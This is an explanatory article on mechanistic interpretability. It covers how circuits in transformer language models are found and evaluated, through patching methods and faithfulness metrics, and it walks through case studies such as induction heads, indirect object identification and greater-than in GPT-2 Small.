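# From toy models to real language models: how many circuits are understood, and what reverse engineering larger models would take

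## Circuits, the methods for finding them, and the count of 2022

A circuit is a small set of parts inside a neural network that together carry out one identifiable behaviour, using an algorithm that people can write down. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn the numbers a network learned in training back into the procedures they implement, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In December 2022 Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, wrote that language models had "maybe three" published examples of well-understood circuits, and he wanted at least 20. He described the ultimate goal as reverse engineering real frontier language models, the most capable of their time.

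Even a count of three may have been too high. Nanda's glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives three examples of well-understood circuits, but one of them detects curves in an image model, so only two are in language models.

Much of the groundwork came from toy models, which researchers build or train to be easy to study. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzed language models with at most two layers, omitting one of the two usual kinds of layer, and compared them with GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Nanda used the phrase circuits "in the wild" for the next step, which is to choose one specific thing that an ordinary model can do and work out how it does it, even though nobody designed the model to be easy to interpret. He was inspired by *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and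 colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, picks the right name to finish a sentence, a task known as indirect object identification. Nanda acknowledged that there is an obvious objection to studying a hand-picked task in a tiny model, but answered that the work had already produced principles and tools for later use.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

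The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each later layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and can have tens of thousands in large models. Because the input to each part of the model is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts, a researcher studying a circuit can remove or replace one term of the sum and leave the others unchanged.

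Two kinds of layer write to the stream. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which work side by side and move information from one position in the text to another. For position $i$, a head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over the positions $j$ up to and including $i$, and then writes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the formula separates two questions: the weights $A$ determine where the head reads from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 in all.

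MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information at a single position. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Nanda gives the step from "ice cream" to "sundae" as an example of where a model probably needs these layers. The previous token must be "ice" *and* the current one "cream", since neither "ice rink" nor "clotted cream" should lead to "sundae", and a purely linear operation can't compute that "and". Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLP layers than with attention heads, and called this a major weakness of their work. A year later, Nanda wrote that nobody had yet published a single fully understood transformer neuron.

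After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, then its probability is $p_a = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$.

Most circuit studies track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary" and the natural wrong one is "John", so the logit difference is $z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$. This equals $\log(p_{\text{Mary}}/p_{\text{John}})$, because the softmax divides by the same sum for both names. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small over 100,000 sentences of this type. On a sentence with that difference, the model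 gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two main reasons to measure the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary". First, parts of the model that raise the score of every name drop out of the difference, so it isolates the choice between the two names. Second, each part adds to the stream and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas the same increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, an intervention that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference by lowering the score of a wrong answer the model had favoured, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

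### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower". A common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the intermediate values the network computes), and that the activation vector's length along that direction gives the feature's strength. Nanda acknowledges in his glossary that the notion of a feature is fuzzy.

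A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. A researcher can't tell from its firing which of them the network has detected, so a circuit described in terms of neurons is hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of attention heads in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. It appears there when features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Superposition among neurons makes some of them polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The network might have no more features than neurons, and the features'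 directions might just not line up with individual neurons.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

All three methods change something inside a running model and measure the effect on the output. One pair of sentences can show how they differ.

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

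The two sentences differ by only one word and have the same number of tokens, so their token positions line up. The logit difference, Mary minus John, should be positive for the clean sentence and negative for the corrupted one. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain late attention head matters at the final word, "to".

Ablation needs only the clean sentence. The researcher runs the model, replaces the head's output with something uninformative, and measures how far the logit difference falls. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used the average instead. If the head copies names, its average output preserves the information that some name comes next, but not which one. They averaged over sentences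 with three unrelated names because every ordinary sentence in the task repeats a name, and an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

Activation patching brings in the corrupted sentence:

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the clean sentence, but overwrite the chosen head's output at "to" with the saved one.
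3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read off the logit difference.

If the difference collapses, the head was carrying information that depends on who gave the drink. Both sentences are in English, mention a store and call for a name, so the patch leaves that shared information unchanged. Ablation lacks this control because it destroys whatever the head was carrying. Repeating the procedure for every head and position maps where the relevant information is.

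The copying can also go from the clean run into the corrupted one, to see whether it brings "Mary" back. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction "denoising" and the reverse "noising", and warn that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a part is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If a part C works only when it receives correct input from both A and B, corrupting either A or B breaks the output, so noising finds all three. Restoring A alone does not repair the output, because B is still wrong. If C instead needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect, because B still provides the input C needs, but denoising finds both A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda think that real transformers can contain both arrangements, so a sweep in one direction can miss parts that matter.

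The choice of corrupted sentence also determines what the experiment can find. In the pair above, the right answer changes from Mary to John and moves from the first slot in "Mary and John" to the second. If the researcher had swapped the two names everywhere ("John and Mary … Mary gave"), the answer would have changed but stayed in the first slot. Patching would then find the parts of the model that carry the name but miss any that carry only its position.

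Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests connections between components. An ordinary patch to a head in a middle layer changes the input of everything after it, so a fall in the logit difference doesn't show whether the head acted on the output directly or affected where a later head attends. In path patching, the researcher again runs the clean sentence but sends the middle head's corrupted output to only one receiver, such as the later head. The other heads on the way keep their clean values, and the layers after the receiver compute normally. A large drop in the logit difference means that this connection matters. If patching the direct route to the logits changes nothing, the head's influence must pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits towards the input, first finding the heads that affected the logits directly, then the heads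 that affected those.

### Faithfulness

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the standard check is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. Marks and colleagues express this as a ratio, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the same form:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

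Here $m$ is the chosen measure, usually the logit difference averaged over many prompts. Its value is $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ when only the circuit runs normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ with every part ablated. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ removes whatever score the model would get with no information about the particular prompt.

Suppose, for illustration, that the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, and 3.3 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the gap in logit difference between the fully ablated model and the full model.

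A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible because some parts of a model make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model. If the invented circuit had reached a logit difference of 5.4, its faithfulness would be 1.4. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that invite a misreading halfway through, reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for one circuit and 3.48 for another. The second circuit scores higher on the task than the full model, but it matches the model less closely than a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 would.

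Mueller and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the use of one word for two different aims. Some researchers want to find the parts that help the model do the task, so for them a higher score is better. Others want to find every part with a strong effect, helpful or harmful, so for them the best score is exactly 1. The second aim fits reverse engineering more closely, since an account of what the model does ought to include the parts that hurt its performance.

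Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues used the plain difference between model and circuit, which was 0.46 out of 3.56, and so reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. That percentage doesn't account for the fully ablated score, $m(\varnothing)$. In the invented example, the same calculation would give 82.5% where the normalised formula gives 80%, and the gap widens as $m(\varnothing)$ moves away from zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift the score significantly.

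Evaluating a circuit also has to take its size into account, because the full model, taken as its own circuit, has a faithfulness of exactly 1 and explains nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the model's parts than by one that recovers 90% with 10%.

### Locating, explaining, and understanding a whole model

Papers that report a circuit can make quite different claims. The most modest claim is that particular heads and connections in the model account for most of the behaviour, and faithfulness is evidence for exactly this. Mueller and colleagues treat finding these parts, which they call "circuit localization", as a task of its own. They define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation, without requiring that anyone know what the nodes do.

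Explaining a circuit means saying what each part reads, what it computes, and how later parts use the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. A faithfulness score supports the choice of parts but does not test the hypotheses. Two researchers could explain the same 20 heads in contradictory ways and get the same score, because the score depends only on which heads are included. An explanation needs its own tests, such as checking a prediction about what a head will do on text unlike the prompts that suggested the explanation.

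The two aims can even conflict. To keep hand-labelling manageable for a subject–verb agreement circuit in a model of 70 million parameters, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a part. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuit of Wang and colleagues did far better on its own measure, and they proposed a role for each class of head in it. But they also wrote that they did not understand several components, including the effect of the MLP layers.

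Understanding a whole model is a much larger claim. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. Any single circuit falls far short of this standard, because patching evidence covers only the kind of prompt the researcher used. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, so their results provide little evidence about what the same heads do in a recipe or a legal contract.

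Nanda's "maybe three" was a count of explained circuits, but his ultimate goal was to explain a whole frontier model. Twenty explained circuits would still cover only 20 narrow behaviours. They would bring that goal closer if the same parts and tricks recur across tasks and models, because each new circuit would then take less effort to explain than the last. In 2022 there was little evidence of such recurrence beyond induction heads, pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence, which Elhage and colleagues had found in their two-layer models.

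## Circuits worked out by hand in toy and small models

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. They ran patching experiments a few connections at a time, looked at where each head attended, and read what they could directly from the weights. The induction circuit is the simplest of these, and parts of it reappear in more complicated circuits.

### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has one attention layer and no MLP layers. Each head learns rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely to come next". In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to use these rules mainly to copy earlier tokens to places where they were plausible.

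The rules have odd side effects. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current word ("in" or "at") affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", while what the head writes depends on "keep" alone. A head in a one-layer model also has no information about what came just before the token it attends to, which it would need to continue a repeated sequence.

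A second layer removes this limit. Take the sequence "lamp river cloud lamp", whose words have no connection to one another, and suppose the model has just read the second "lamp". The best guess for the next word is "river", since "river" followed "lamp" last time. The circuit gets there in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "river" now records both that the token here is "river" and that the token before it was "lamp".
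2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "lamp" compares the current token with the previous-token record at each earlier position. The match is at "river", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "river".

If "river" comes next, the same steps lead to "cloud". If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

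The matching in step 2 depends on how a head computes its attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head forms a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the position it writes to and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each position it could read from. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}.$$

Write $e(t)$ for the vector the model looks up for token $t$, and $p(t)$ for what the previous-token head writes when it copies $t$. The stream at position $j$ then contains $e(t_j) + p(t_{j-1})$, so one of the terms in $q_i \cdot k_j$ is

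$$e(t_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, p(t_{j-1}).$$

In an induction head, this term is large when the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token ($t_{j-1} = t_i$). Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's keys.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the model could not rely on ordinary statistics about which words follow which. They also checked the weights. If a head copies, the matrix that maps each attended token to its effect on the logits should mostly raise that token's own logit, and its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The matrix that does the matching should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction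 heads scored near the maximum for both matrices. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, since, as they note, such a matrix can still lower the logits of some attended tokens.

A later correction showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram of which heads feed which had suggested that the induction heads relied on a single first-layer head, because the code that produced it had a bug. The three steps above are therefore the minimal mechanism, and the actual model does something more complex.

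The circuit also comes from a model without MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. However, Elhage and colleagues reported induction heads built the same way in large models.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They made test sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 first names and with places and objects from a short list, all single tokens. GPT-2 Small scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

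A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out this procedure. (An early abstract gave 28.) In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
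| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John" and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", read that signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
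| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are missing |

Each head matters only at particular words. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

Wang and colleagues found the groups in roughly the reverse of this order, by path patching backwards from the logits. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads, the name movers, gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. To check that the name movers copy names in general, the researchers computed from the weights what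 each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". They patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Without the correct signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

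The signal could consist of the name to avoid or the place to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which they disagree. Swapping only the first two names, for example, gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but its first occurrence has moved to the other slot. They copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences like this into runs on the original ones. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. When they instead kept the position and reversed the name, it fell only to 1.77. A simple sum fits the results fairly well:

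$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one, and −1 for the reversed one. The heads therefore transmit mostly a position in the text and, more weakly, the name itself.

Patching further back, into what the S-inhibition heads copy, led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, which both appear to supply the pointer. The induction heads attend to the token after the earlier "John", just as they would in a repeated sequence, but here the useful part of their output is the location rather than the token they find there. Their behavior on repeated sequences alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to their role in this circuit. Finally, patching into the induction heads' keys led to the two previous-token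 heads, as the two-layer account would predict.

### How well the indirect object circuit held up in its own tests

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had missed no copies of the name movers, they ablated all three at once and expected the behaviour to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and one of the negative heads, 10.7, now favoured the right answer. From the heads that were in no other group, they kept the eight with the strongest effect, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, might have made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

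The backups show why a high faithfulness score isn't enough. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. A researcher who finds one gets perfect faithfulness and misses half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when only the parts in $X$ run normally, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. For every such $K$,

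$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In words, the circuit and the model should suffer equally when the same heads are missing from both. In the example of the two identical circuits, removing the one that the researcher found leaves nothing of $C$, while the model still works.

There are far too many sets $K$ to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, and found that the gap was small. Then they searched for bad cases, building up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference (by coincidence the same percentage as the circuit's faithfulness). These sets mixed heads from several groups. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit and the model react very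 differently to losing certain combinations of heads, so the model has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads don't capture. Wang and colleagues could not explain what was missing.

Their third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head, there should be some set of other heads in the circuit such that, once they are removed, removing that head too changes the result. All 26 heads passed, in the sense that each could shift the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but for two of the backup heads the shift was only from 0.45 to 0.41.

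A comparison with a simpler circuit makes the faithfulness score look even less informative. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head version without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit scored better on faithfulness. In the completeness test, it did clearly worse than the larger circuit on random sets and whole groups of heads, but both failed about equally badly on the worst sets their search found.

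Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make errors. If it finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of John instead brought the rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase. They conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. They also did not fully understand the failure, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern that the original prompts never produce.

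Much remained unexplained even on the original prompts. Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or exactly how the model encodes the position signal. The largest gap is the MLP layers, which have no role in the circuit description. Ablating any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but ablating all of those after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the behaviour depends on them jointly.

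Indirect object identification can be done with a simpler circuit than the one in GPT-2 Small. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on only this task. A model with two layers of one head each did about as well as one with several heads. Much of the GPT-2 Small circuit's complexity probably arises because the same heads also have to contribute to the model's other predictions.

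### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a behaviour that depends on the MLP layers. Their prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They built the prompts from 120 nouns for things that last and years from the 12th to the 18th century. They left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would never normally produce those as two tokens.

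Because many answers are right, a logit difference between two tokens would not do. If $y_0$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of ending $y$, they measured

$$\sum_{y > y_0} p_y - \sum_{y \le y_0} p_y,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817. For the corrupted prompts they changed the start year's last two digits to 01, which makes almost any ending acceptable. A part of the model that receives this input should then stop distinguishing endings above 32 from those below it.

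Path patching backwards from the logits revealed a circuit of seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11). Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the indirect object circuit. Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens, which converts a part's output into token scores as if it were the final stream. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of exactly the years above the start year. Layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years, and layer 8 affects the scores mostly through the later layers.

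When only the circuit's paths received the real start year and everything else received 01, the score was 0.727, which Hanna and colleagues give as 89.5% of the original. When the two inputs were swapped, the score dropped to −0.366. Together these results are good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on these prompts.

How the MLP layers compare the numbers is much less clear. Hanna and colleagues found that patching most of layer 10's 3,072 neurons individually made almost no difference. No single neuron could do the comparison, because the right pattern of scores changes with the start year, and a neuron can only vary the strength of one fixed pattern. Together, the ten most important neurons produced a rough version of greater-than, and including more neurons improved it.

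They also looked for a number line inside the model that it might use to compare years. The inputs to the MLP layers were neatly ordered by year when projected onto two dimensions, but this ordering explained at most part of the comparison. Ablating those two dimensions changed performance very little, and removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 0.817 to 0.647.

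Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a prompt about price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, and they had to add another MLP layer and two heads to reach 90.3%. The model also uses the circuit on prompts where it gives wrong answers. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same parts and still predicts years after 32, although the war must have started earlier. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where a number above 32 would be correct, the model relies on entirely different parts and repeats 32.

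These results could reflect a lookup table, in which the MLP layers have memorised which endings go with each start year, or a limited ability to order numbers. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic.

### Python docstrings in a four-layer model

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a toy model, though it was trained on ordinary English and Python code. A docstring is the description at the top of a Python function, and one common style lists the function's arguments in order, each after the word "param". If the arguments are load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already described load and size, then the word after the next "param" should be "files". The model predicted the correct argument about 75% of the time.

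The model could find "size" in the function's definition and take the argument after it, count lines and take the third argument, or exclude names that have already occurred twice. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model does at least the first two. To isolate the first, they added extra argument names to the definition so that the other methods would give wrong answers. The model was right on 56% of these altered prompts, compared with 17% by chance.

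They patched from prompts in which they had replaced one set of names at a time with random words: the answer, the other arguments in the definition, or the names in the docstring. This let them follow each piece of information separately:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies "size" onto the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there onto "files". The position of "files" now holds a record that "size" came shortly before.
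2. At the last "param", head 1.4 works as an induction head. It attends to what followed the previous "param", which was "size", and copies that name to the current position.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the two records, attend to "files" in the definition, and copy it to the output.

This is the induction mechanism, except that the key carries a token from two places back instead of one. In the same prompt, head 1.4 attends to the last few tokens when the current token is a comma and performs induction when it is "param". Heimersheim and Janiak did not find out how it switches between the two.

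The full circuit has eight heads, with four more that support it. One of these, 0.4, helps head 1.4 to prefer the most recent line of the docstring. With all other heads patched, the eight gave the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. Chance is about 17%, so the eight heads recover about 64% of the full model's improvement over chance. Adding three more heads raised accuracy to 58%, slightly better than the full model, but two of those heads seemed to matter only once the rest of the model was disrupted. Removing two other heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads make the right answer less likely, as in the indirect object circuit.

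The test covered the list of heads but not the connections between them. A head in the list could pass information along a route that the explanation doesn't include, and that information would still count toward the score. *Docstring official*, the documentation for a later re-implementation of the circuit, also notes that the original left some token positions unspecified. That makes the explanation harder to test exactly as Heimersheim and Janiak intended.

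### Copy suppression by a single head

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what a single attention head does, whereas the studies so far started from a task and looked for the parts that carry it out. The head is 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the two heads that lower the right name's score in the indirect object task. The paper studies it on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages made to resemble the model's training data.

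Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because it has just appeared and models often copy. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It explains why the head looked harmful in the indirect object task, where the copied name is the right answer. On ordinary text, copy suppression improves the model's predictions on average.

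Much of the evidence comes from the weights, so it does not depend on any set of prompts. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. In 95.7% of cases, the head attends most to the position holding the token the model is predicting. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, so the head might merely have been matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using the current token in place of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

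To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything else the head does. They kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and kept only the part of each response that lowers that token's own score. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence with only copy suppression left, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ the average with the head's direct effect on the output ablated, the share explained is

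$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The share rose to 88.1% on the 1% of cases in which ablating the head changed the output most. McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly, and they don't know why models develop such heads. When the name movers are ablated, they attribute 39% of the resulting compensation to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress when nothing is copying the name.

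### What hand analysis can and cannot show

A circuit worked out by hand gives an algorithm specific enough to be proved wrong. The account of induction in two-layer models, for example, would have failed if the heads had attended at random on random tokens. The evidence for the greater-than circuit is more surprising, because the same parts that produce the right answer on one prompt produce a mistake on another. Testing only the model's answers could have revealed that mistake, but not that it had the same cause as the correct answers.

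These successes don't show how much of a model could be reverse engineered in the same way, because researchers picked the behaviours partly for being easy to study. Wang and colleagues chose their task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". Hanna and colleagues designed a simple task around what a small model could do and how it splits numbers into tokens. Heimersheim and Janiak searched code for cases where a four-layer model did much better than a three-layer one, took the clearest example, and then altered the prompts to isolate one of the methods the model used. Researchers also return to familiar tasks for convenience. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, partly because the answer is a single token and easy to score, and partly because the results can be compared with earlier work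 on the circuit.

Researchers have good reason to start with behaviours that are easy to define and score, because it is hard to test a new method on any other kind. But if such behaviours are rare, explaining ten of them would be little evidence that the next behaviour of interest can be explained too. For example, when a model plans an argument, there is no single right next token, and there may be no short algorithm to compare the model's computation with.

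Narrow prompts also limit what researchers can conclude about a single head. On the indirect object templates, head 10.7 seems to hurt the model's performance, and its usefulness shows only on ordinary text. In the docstring model, head 1.4 acts as an induction head at one word but not a few words earlier. Studying a head across all kinds of text avoids this problem, but doing so for one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads took a whole paper, which still left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

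## Whether the same circuits appear in other models and at larger sizes

Nearly all circuits described so far come from GPT-2 Small or toy models, so researchers have repeated some findings in other models. How well a finding holds in other models depends on whether one compares individual attention heads or the algorithm they carry out together.

### Induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters

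*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. Others were ordinary language models, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion.

A head's mechanism is much harder to read from the weights once a model has MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Heads that meet this definition formed in every ordinary model they studied with more than one layer.

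The definition of an induction head does not specify how the head finds the right token. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism from the one in the two-layer models. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The behaviour therefore recurs across model sizes, but the circuit behind it may vary from model to model.

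Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting better the more text it has already read. They measured this as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, where the loss is $-\log p$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In trained models with more than one layer, the loss on the 500th token is about 0.4 lower, so the model gives that token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average.

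Part of the evidence is that induction heads formed in the same short window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in which the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The difference then stayed level. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never gained much in-context learning.

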